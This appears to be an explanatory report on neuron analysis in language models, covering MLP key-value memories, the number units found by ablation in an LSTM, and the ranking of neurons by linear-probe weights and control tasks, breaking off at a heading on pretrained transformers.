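# Finding salient neurons and neuron groups in language models by probing, clustering and causal analysis

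## What counts as a neuron, a concept and a salient neuron

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text or a word blanked out of it. To make a prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should represent. In neuron analysis, researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and which of them, singly or in small groups, matter for a grammatical property, a fact or a behaviour.

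At first, researchers looked for salient neurons by hand. In 2015 and 2016, two groups inspected small recurrent networks and came across neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line lengths and negation (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of neurons by hand, so from about 2017 researchers wrote procedures to rank them automatically. Different procedures often pick different neurons, partly because the people who wrote them had different definitions of a neuron and of what makes one matter.

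### Activations and neurons

An *activation* is the value that one of the network's internal numbers takes for a given input. If a model processes the sentence "The dogs bark" and the twelfth number in the seventh layer is 0.8 at the word "dogs", then 0.8 is that neuron's activation on that word in that sentence. The value will usually be different for another word, or for the same word in another sentence.

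A *neuron* is one scalar dimension of a network's internal state, but a network has many internal states. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any component. According to the survey, other papers call the same thing a feature, an expert or a unit. Individual studies use narrower definitions, which differ from one another.

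Several early studies used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined a model with two layers of 650 LSTM cells and numbered these neurons from 1 to 1,300. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied LSTMs that translate or predict text and counted each dimension of their 500-dimensional states as a neuron.

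Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have more candidates for what counts as a neuron. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between word positions, and a feed-forward part, or *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector, the *residual stream*. In BERT-base, a much-studied model that fills in blanked-out words, this vector has 768 dimensions. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) uses the multilingual version of BERT and treats the 768 dimensions of a layer's output as its neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) instead studies *MLP neurons*, the 3,072 intermediate values inside the MLP in each of BERT-base's 12 layers. "A neuron in layer 9 of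 BERT" can therefore mean one of 768 output dimensions or one of 3,072 MLP neurons, and a finding about one kind does not carry over to the other.

There is also a mathematical reason to keep MLP neurons and residual stream dimensions apart, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives for studying only MLP neurons. If someone rotated the axes of the residual stream, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, every dimension would hold a different mixture. The model's predictions would still be the same, leaving aside details of normalisation, so the architecture favours no particular set of axes there. Inside the MLP, a rotation would change the result because the network applies a nonlinear function to each value separately. That makes it more likely, though far from certain, that a single MLP neuron means something on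 its own. There is less reason to expect this of the 768 output dimensions, so studies of them have to show it by experiment.

### The MLP layer as a sum

With the constant bias terms left out, the output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the layer at one word position. Each neuron $i$ has two lists of weights, $k_i$ and $v_i$, which have as many entries as $h$ and are fixed once training ends. The dot product $k_i \cdot h$ is large when $h$ points in the direction of $k_i$, and applying the function $\sigma$ to it gives the neuron's activation $a_i$. In the simplest case $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds $v_i$, multiplied by $a_i$, to the residual stream. With ReLU, a neuron whose dot product is 2.5 adds 2.5 times $v_i$,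 and one whose dot product is −3 adds nothing.

Some models are more complicated. BERT uses a smoother function that lets small negative values through. Many newer models, including Llama 3, multiply each activation by a second, input-dependent number (a *gate*) before the output step. The output is still a weighted sum of the $v_i$, but the dot product with $k_i$ no longer determines the weight by itself. The notation here comes from *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025), which mentions gating in a footnote.

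Sukhbaatar and colleagues noticed in 2019 that this sum resembles a lookup table, with the $k_i$ as *keys* and the $v_i$ as *values*. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) investigated what meaning the entries in such a table might have. They sampled 160 keys from a transformer with 16 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons per layer, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. One key in the first layer was most active on passages ending in "substitutes", and another in the last layer was most active on passages about television shows. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, while those in the higher layers were more often about topic.

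The researchers converted each value $v_i$ into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that followed in the passage that best matched the corresponding key. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers. Agreement rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

The evidence for readable keys is much stronger than the evidence for readable values, but it has limits. Each key had one annotator, a student who saw only the passages that activated the key most, so the labels do not cover what moderate activations mean. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, an early hint that one neuron can have several meanings. Neurons seldom act alone, either. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed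 from the top word of every value in it. Despite these limits, the key-value interpretation has lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found MLP neurons almost as readable as the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations in more interpretable pieces.

### Concepts, probes and features

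A *concept* is a property of inputs or outputs that a researcher can label, such as "plural noun" or "capital of". Sajjad and colleagues define it loosely as a group of words that belong together linguistically, such as words ending in "-ed" or names of cities. Barez and colleagues define it more broadly as any reusable unit of information, including units for which people have no word. A method that begins with a list of labels can find only concepts that people can name.

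A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. To probe for tense, a researcher might record 768 activations for each of several thousand verbs, label each verb as past or present, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well on verbs it has not seen, the activations contain information about tense. Belinkov (2021) describes probing as simple and widely used, but devotes much of *Probing Classifiers* to its shortcomings.

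*Ablation* means fixing a neuron's activation, usually at zero, to see what changes. Lakretz and colleagues ablated each unit of their LSTM in turn, each time checking whether the model still assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet" when the subject was singular.

A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated concepts, for example river names and closing brackets. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect what the model does with each concept. Gurnee and colleagues, among others, have shown that such neurons are common. The usual explanation is that a network has more things to represent than neurons, so it represents them with overlapping combinations of neurons (*superposition*).

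A *feature* is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons treated as a single unit. Suppose a model encoded past tense as 0.6 times neuron 40 plus 0.8 times neuron 91, and both neurons also took part in other combinations. The combination would follow tense closely, even though neither neuron would look like a tense neuron on its own. Some papers use these terms differently. Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input, which is closer to what this report calls a concept, and Barez and colleagues include curved structures as well as straight directions. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) uses "activation space" only for the activations of the feed-forward layers.

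### Three things to look for

A *salient neuron* is one that a method ranks high, either for a concept or for the model's output in general. Dalvi and colleagues produced both kinds of ranking. They used labelled words for the first. For the second, they used no labels and ranked neurons highest if they had a close counterpart in separately trained copies of the model.

Sajjad and colleagues classify work in the field by its inputs and outputs. The activations can be seen as a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each word of a corpus. The most common aim is to start from a concept and produce a ranked list of neurons. For example, researchers mark the columns for plural nouns and rank the rows by how well they separate marked columns from unmarked ones. Others start from a neuron and look for its concepts. They find the words where the neuron's row has its highest values and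 name what those words share, as the students did for the keys. The third aim is to divide a set of neurons into subsets that encode similar knowledge. Researchers do this by comparing rows with each other, and they need no labels until they decide what each subset is about.

A *neuron group* is a set of neurons that together carry a concept or act alike. The best group of ten need not consist of the ten best individual neurons, since two strong neurons may carry the same information. There are roughly 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten neurons from 768, which is too many to check. Antverg and Belinkov point out that finding the best subset is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general procedure is known. Every ranking method is therefore an approximation, and each simplifies the problem differently.

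### Present in a neuron, or used by the model

If a probe predicts plural nouns from a handful of neurons with 95 percent accuracy, the information is present in those neurons, but the model may not use it. The vector for "dogs" has to contain enough information to distinguish that word from others, and the word's number follows from its identity, so a probe may be able to recover number even if nothing later in the network depends on it. In terms of the sum above, information about a concept is present when $a_i$ varies with the concept, and the model uses it when the term $a_i v_i$ changes what the model predicts about that concept. A probe tests only whether the information is present, so testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activation and observing the output.

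Whether a neuron appears to matter also depends on how its value is changed. Antverg and Belinkov found that in most of their settings they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without raising the model's error rate. Other neurons may hold copies of the same information, so this doesn't show that the model had no use for those 400. In one test, zeroing 50 neurons that they had ranked high for grammatical gender in Spanish never produced the intended error, which was the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same 50 towards the values typical of the other gender produced that error in 37 percent of predictions. Across their experiments, the neurons that encode an attribute and the neurons that the model uses for it overlapped but were not the same.

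Interventions also have a limitation. Sajjad and colleagues note that when a method scores neurons by their effect on a prediction, a high score shows that the neuron matters to that prediction but not which concept it carries.

Shafran and colleagues object that earlier work, which picked out salient neurons and neuron groups by probing, clustering, concept alignment and causal analysis, generally relied on concepts chosen in advance or on scores for single neurons, "rather than recovering features directly from activation structure itself". Activation structure here means the patterns of joint activity among neurons before anyone attaches a label. The claim has to be tested for each method, since clustering, for example, can group neurons without labels.

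## Two units that carry grammatical number in a recurrent language model

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun stands between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets". A model that reads one word at a time has to retain the grammatical number of "boy" while it processes "near the cars". Lakretz and colleagues traced this information in an LSTM to two of its 1,300 neurons.

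### The model and the test sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues had trained the LSTM to predict the next word in Wikipedia text for *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). The training text had about 80 million words and no grammatical labels. The LSTM's two layers of cells feed an output layer that assigns each of 50,000 words a probability of coming next.

Linzen and colleagues argued in 2016 that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network long-distance agreement. To check this, Gulordava and colleagues tested their models on real sentences and on nonsense versions, made by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with random words of the same grammatical form. The English LSTMs preferred the right verb form in 81.0 percent of the real sentences and 74.1 percent of the nonsense ones, where meaning could not help. So the models had learned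 something about agreement, but these scores do not show how they handle it internally.

Lakretz and colleagues used natural sentences that Linzen's group had collected, and added seven types of sentence they built themselves. The simplest was "the boy greets the guy" and the hardest "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy". All sentences of a type had the same structure, filled with words from small pools (20 nouns, 15 verbs). When a second noun came before the verb, they varied its number as well as the subject's, which gave four conditions with 600 sentences each. The model's score is the percentage of sentences in which it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50.

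### Switching off one unit at a time

The researchers ablated the LSTM cells one at a time and ran all the tests after each ablation. Two cells in the second layer, units 776 and 988, stood out.

| Test sentences | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun between ("the boys near the car greet") | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| Singular subject, plural noun between ("the boy near the cars greets") | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
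| Both nouns plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| Both nouns singular | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10 points. No other unit consistently reduced the model's accuracy to chance when the two nouns differed in number.

The selectivity of the damage is better evidence than its size. If zeroing unit 776 had simply disrupted the network, performance would also have dropped on sentences with singular subjects, but it didn't. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

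Natural sentences alone would not have revealed the singular unit, because a mixed test set dilutes an effect that occurs in one kind of sentence. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the sentences had a singular subject followed by a plural noun, a drop of 33 points on those sentences would lower the overall score by less than 7 points, which is easy to overlook among 1,300 ablations. The constructed sentences, however, cover only a few structures and a few dozen words. The drop on natural sentences shows that unit 776 matters outside these templates, but there is no comparable evidence for unit 988.

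### How unit 988 stores a singular subject

An LSTM cell has a stored value $C$ and an activation $h$, which is the part that other cells receive. At each word $t$ it updates both:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

For a single cell, each of these is a single number. The candidate $\tilde{C}_t$, between −1 and 1, is a new value that the cell computes at the current word. The three gates lie between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate the cell adds to its stored value, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value stays, so a forget gate of 1 keeps all of it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the stored value reaches the rest of the network.

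Here is "the boy near the cars greets" in unit 988, with invented round numbers that follow the pattern Lakretz and colleagues measured:

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.14 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.14 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.14 |

At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears earlier information. The input gate opens and lets in a negative value, which represents a singular subject in this unit. The input gate has not quite closed at "near". Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay is useful for compound nouns such as "garden chairs", in which the second noun determines the number.

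After that, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the update reduces to $C_t = C_{t-1}$. The word "cars" produces a different candidate value, but the cell multiplies it by zero.

After reading "cars", the model has to predict the verb. The output gate opens, and the activation becomes tanh(−1.14), or about −0.81. The final layer multiplies this activation by a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary. The weights from unit 988 to singular verb forms are negative, so the product is positive and raises the score of "greets". A weight of −0.5, for example, would add about 0.4.

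If the sentence had begun with "the boys", the input gate of unit 988 would have stayed nearly shut, and unit 776 would have gone through the same steps instead. Both units store number as a negative value. They also suppress each other. The connections between them are positive, so a negative activation in one unit pushes the other's input and forget gates towards zero.

### The unit that controls the gates

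All this depends on the gates opening and closing at the right words. An LSTM computes its gates from the current word and from the activations of the whole layer at the previous word. For the forget gate,

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at the current word, $h_{t-1}$ holds the layer's previous activations, $U_f$, $W_f$ and $b_f$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Some other unit could therefore hold the gates of 776 and 988 in position, provided that its own activation followed the structure of the sentence.

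Lakretz and colleagues looked for such units using syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 1 at "Ten", rises to 6 at "teachers", and falls to 2 at "are". Depth tends to rise with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 words so that the two were uncorrelated. They then trained a linear regression to predict depth from the activations of all units. The regression explained 85 percent of the variance in depth on sentences not used to train it.

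A few units had unusually large weights in this regression. Such weights are hard to interpret when units are correlated, so the researchers also ablated these units together and compared the damage with that from ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size. Ablating the high-weight units impaired agreement across an intervening noun more than ablating random sets did, although the result was borderline for plural subjects followed directly by "near the car" (p = 0.052).

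The activity of one of them, unit 1150, is easy to interpret. It grows from the subject to its verb, even if a relative clause with another verb comes in between, and then drops abruptly. Measured in standard deviations from the average incoming connection, the unit's weights to the forget gates of the number units, 776 and 988, are 8.1 and 11.2, and those to their input gates are −16.2 and −7.2. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0, which is the "keep" setting in the table above. After the verb its activity turns negative, and the cells can take in a new subject.

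The case for unit 1150 as the controller rests on these weights and on the timing. Ablating it alone did not consistently reduce the model to chance accuracy, and Lakretz and colleagues didn't fix its value to test whether the gates of unit 988 changed in response. Some independent support comes from Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), who examined the same LSTM in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* and found that unit 1150 had more strong connections to the gates of other units than any other cell in its layer.

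### What ablating single units misses

Ablating any single unit did little harm to the model's performance on the simplest sentences, such as "the boy greets the guy". Either the model did not need to store the subject's number for these sentences, or it stored several copies.

Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity of all units except the two number units. They trained it on activity at the subject, then tested it on later words in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. It stayed accurate for several words, but around the second noun its predictions were almost all wrong, because the other units now represented that noun's number. Classifiers that used only one of the number units, 776 or 988, stayed accurate throughout.

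The researchers identified ten such short-range units, which encode the number of the most recent noun. Ablating all ten together reduced agreement accuracy even in the easy sentences, significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. The model therefore encodes number in two ways, with a distributed code that works over short distances and two specialised units that work over long ones. When the model chose the wrong verb form, the long-range units almost always still encoded the correct number, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units interfered.

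Ablating one unit at a time cannot reveal a neuron that has a substitute, and there are far too many groups of units to test them all. In a follow-up on Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) therefore ranked the units by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten.

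They did this for the Italian model of Gulordava and colleagues and for 19 more that they trained from different random starting points. No single ablation brought performance down to chance in any of the 20 models. The most important unit in Gulordava's Italian model, unit 815, stores both numbers, singular as a negative value and plural as a positive one. Ablating it lowered accuracy only from 94 to 75 percent for plural subjects with a singular noun between subject and verb. Ablating the top two units brought average accuracy across models to chance, and ablating larger groups brought it to around 10 percent. Results for grammatical gender were similar, with performance near chance after three units were ablated.

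This kind of training therefore regularly produces a mechanism of a few units, but it does not regularly divide them into one singular and one plural unit. The shortcut can also miss two units that fully replace each other. Removing either one alone does no damage, so both rank low and the group search never reaches them.

A score of 10 percent is far worse than guessing, so the damaged Italian models were systematically predicting the singular. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, had already described a singular default in the English LSTM, which tends to predict the singular unless a plural subject overrides it. They split each activation into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to everything else, and found that plural verb predictions depended strongly on the subject while singular ones did not. This is hard to reconcile with unit 988, whose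 removal lowers accuracy on singular subjects by 33 points. Perhaps the constant bias terms, rather than the word "boy", supply much of what unit 988 stores, but neither study tested this.

Ablating groups of neurons has since become common in transformers, as has mediation, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a neuron. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, treating each dimension of the residual stream as a neuron. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they picked the 1 percent of dimensions whose activation differed most between correct and incorrect sentences, and set those dimensions to zero together.

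Accuracy fell by 7.61 percent on average, compared with 1.68 percent for random dimensions, and the average drop per model ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 percent. In GPT2-XL, one of the seven models, 1 percent of the dimensions is 768, yet the typical effect is far smaller than that of one LSTM cell on its hardest sentences. The comparison is rough because the average covers many phenomena besides agreement. Still, it gives no reason to expect a "unit 988" in every language model, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues warn that picking top units can overlook more distributed representations.

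### What "emergence" means

"Emergence" in the title of the 2019 paper refers to cells specialised for number and syntax arising without grammatical labels in training. The model was trained only to predict the next word. Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings also held for English models with other random initialisations.

The search, however, used labels at every step. The researchers sorted sentences by grammatical number, annotated words with syntactic depth, and scored units one at a time. The objection of Shafran and colleagues therefore applies to the search but not to what the model learned.

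Chien and colleagues measured how long each unit retains context, without using grammatical labels. They had the LSTM read the same passage after different preceding text and counted how many words it took for each unit's activity to converge. In about 70 percent of the 635 second-layer units they could measure, the effect of the earlier text faded in under three words. Unit 1150 took about seven words and ranked 64th. The number units, 776 and 988, took about three and ranked only 129th, possibly because each new subject overwrites them. The ranking confirms that unit 1150 carries context for a long time, but nobody would have picked out the number units from it. Almost all the units with longer timescales still have no known function.

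Lakretz and colleagues use the word "emergence", but they examined finished models and left the question of when the units appear during training for later work. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) has since followed agreement through the training of two sizes of Pythia, a family of transformers with publicly available intermediate versions. The models mastered agreement within the first 2 percent of training, using a diffuse collection of MLP neurons. The number of neurons needed generally shrank afterwards while accuracy stayed about the same, but in the larger model the number needed at the subject fell from 42 to 21 and then rose to 41.

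In the finished larger model, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head, partly by hand. (Arora and colleagues had published an agreement circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons earlier in 2026.) Replacing the smaller circuit's activations with their averages removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active on plural nouns but no more active on singular nouns than on words that aren't nouns, which again fits a singular default. The attention head then carries the number directly to the position where the model predicts the verb, so a transformer doesn't need a cell that holds the number through the words in between.

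### Nested sentences and human readers

An LSTM with so few cells for storing number over a distance should have trouble when a sentence requires it to store two numbers at once, as in "The boy that the farmers near the car watch knows the guy". The model has to match "boy" with "knows" and, inside that span, "farmers" with "watch". The Italian follow-up predicted that the outer pair would occupy the long-range units and that the model would get the number of the inner verb wrong.

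The researchers also predicted that the problem should disappear in two cases. If the inner subject and verb are next to each other ("the boy that the farmers watch knows the guy"), the short-range units may be enough. If the two subject-verb pairs follow one another instead of nesting, the long-range units can reset after the first pair.

The results matched. With successive pairs, the Italian model made almost no errors. With a short inner pair, it made many errors on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, but still did better than chance. With a long inner pair, it fell below chance on the inner verb, mostly giving that verb the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject.

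Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 Italian-speaking students, who each read 540 sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Both the students and the model made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects differed in number. Unlike the model, the students stayed just above chance on the long inner pair (p = 0.028), and lengthening the inner pair did not significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects. The tasks differed slightly, since the students judged a verb they had already read, while the model had to predict the verb.

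Findings about individual neurons rarely predict a failure that nobody had looked for, and this is some of the best evidence that the long-range units do what the ablations suggest. But a later result weakens that evidence. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English versions of the nested sentences. The transformers did well on short inner pairs, and the largest was close to perfect. When three more words separated the inner subject from its verb, all four fell below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". GPT-2 has no LSTM cells and can attend to "man" directly, so a shortage of number units is not an obvious explanation for its errors.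 It may therefore not be the whole explanation for the LSTM's errors either.

Newer models have also had difficulty with nesting in some tests. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), six language models answered comprehension questions about sentences with one to six levels of nesting, and did worse as the nesting deepened. However, the form of the test matters a good deal. According to *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), Hardt found that large language models handle centre-embedded sentences almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

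## Ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe

Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit in turn. Using a linear probe takes much less work, because researchers train it once on the activations of all the neurons and then rank the neurons by their weights in the probe.

### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest.

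A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30 percent of film reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent. The unit also affected what the model wrote. Holding it at 1 produced positive reviews, and holding it at −1 produced negative ones with an occasional positive sentence.

Sentiment may be a special case, since it helps predict so much of a product review. For a concept spread over more neurons, researchers need a full ranking.

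### From weights to a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues developed a general procedure, Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Their probe is a logistic regression that predicts the label $l_i$ of each word $i$, such as "verb" or "noun", from the word's vector of activations $z_i$. Each label $l$ has its own list of weights $\theta_l$, with one weight per neuron, and the probe computes

$$P_\theta(l \mid z_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

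Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two terms penalize large weights. L1 adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

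L1 and L2 penalties distribute weight differently among duplicate neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 from the pair. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, so it doesn't favor either split. The L2 penalty is 1 for the uneven split but 0.5 for the even one, so L2 spreads weight across duplicates. When neurons are very similar but not identical, L1 tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps can depend on small variations in the data. L1 also pushes small weights all the way to zero, because its penalty on a weight of 0.01 is 0.01, whereas the L2 penalty is only 0.0001.

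Either penalty alone can distort a ranking. With L1, one of two near-duplicate neurons may rank first and the other last. With L2, ten duplicates may each get a tenth of the weight and rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicates. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties together, called the *elastic net*, to find specialised single neurons as well as correlated groups. With both constants set to 0.00001, the penalties lowered the probe's accuracy on English parts of speech only from 94.01 to 93.40 percent.

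For a single label, the ranking follows the absolute weights, since a strongly negative weight is as informative as a strongly positive one. To combine several labels, the algorithm starts with a small percentage $p$. For each label, it takes the fewest top neurons whose absolute weights make up at least $p$ percent of that label's total. It adds these neurons to the list, raises $p$ and repeats the step until it reaches 100 percent. Here is a case with three neurons and two labels:

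| Neuron | Absolute weight for "verb" | Absolute weight for "noun" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

At 10 percent, neuron 1 is enough for "verb" and neuron 3 is enough for "noun", so both enter the list. The list stays the same until $p$ passes 60 percent, when neuron 1 no longer covers "verb" by itself and neuron 2 joins. Neurons 1 and 3 therefore tie for first place, followed by neuron 2.

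When Antverg and Belinkov tested the method, they instead sorted neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels. This breaks the tie in the example, giving 0.40 for neuron 3, 0.35 for neuron 1 and 0.25 for neuron 2. They changed the sorting because they found that the original algorithm gave every label an equal share of the places in the ranking, even if one label had ten important neurons and another had two.

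A weight also depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. If a neuron's values were all ten times smaller, the probe would need a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and the neuron would rise in the ranking without carrying any more information. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of activations differs strikingly between layers, and recommend rescaling each neuron before training the probe.

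### Tests on translation and language models

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs that translate between English and French and from German to English, and on LSTM language models. They trained the probes on 20,000 sentences. As a baseline, they gave each word the tag it most often had in the training data, and gave unknown words the most frequent tag overall.

| Labels | Baseline | Translation model | Language model |
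|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| English parts of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| German parts of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.5% |

The probes beat the baseline in ten of twelve cases, but never by more than 6 points. The baseline uses only the identity of the word, so a probe could get most of its accuracy by recognising words, without any more general information about grammar.

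To check the ranking, the researchers kept some of the neurons in the probe's input and set the rest to zero. For English parts of speech in the translation model, accuracy fell from 93.5 percent to 69.8 percent when they kept only the top tenth of the neurons, and to 15.8 percent when they kept only the bottom tenth. This is a weak test because the ranking comes from the same probe's weights, and removing the inputs with the smallest weights is bound to do less harm.

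Training a new probe on each tenth of the neurons is fairer. In the translation model, the top tenth then gave 89.1 percent and the bottom tenth 80.6 percent. So the ranking picks out more informative neurons, but even those at the bottom carry much of the information. The gap was wider in the language model, at 85.8 against 62.4 percent. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that the translation model spreads information more evenly, but they add that it also differs in architecture, since it processes sentences in both directions and the language model in only one.

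Zeroing the translation model's top neurons for parts of speech or semantic tags hurt translation less than zeroing neurons that had close counterparts in separately trained models. The neurons that best predict these labels are therefore not the ones translation depends on most.

### Open and closed classes

Dalvi and colleagues counted how many top neurons it took to reach 25 percent of a label's total weight. Open classes such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, which keep gaining new words, took several dozen. Closed classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, took fewer. Words like "when" and "where" took fewer than ten, and the names of the months took only a couple.

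Closed classes may need fewer neurons partly because they have few members. A probe has to recognise only twelve words to detect months, but thousands to detect verbs. Of the ten words that most activated neuron 1925 of the English–French model, nine were months and the tenth was "presidential", so this neuron comes close to detecting months alone. The difference in neuron counts could therefore reflect the size of the vocabulary in each class as much as the way the model organises grammar.

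Other neurons are harder to describe with a list of words. Neuron 1902 was strongly positive for verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative for past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated".

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise words. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it fixed. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs, and "the" as a verb. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two accuracies:

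$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe was hardly more accurate on the real tags but memorised far more of the random ones. This is a good argument for linear probes, although the linear probe's score on random tags shows that it can memorise a lot too.

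Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to the design of these control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike natural language. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not whether it did so on the real labels.

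Researchers have adapted the idea to other shortcuts that probes can take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to states that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B compute while they reason step by step. A probe could succeed on these states by detecting how far into the reasoning each one occurs, so the control task assigns a random label to each position instead of each word.

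### The same method in pretrained transformers

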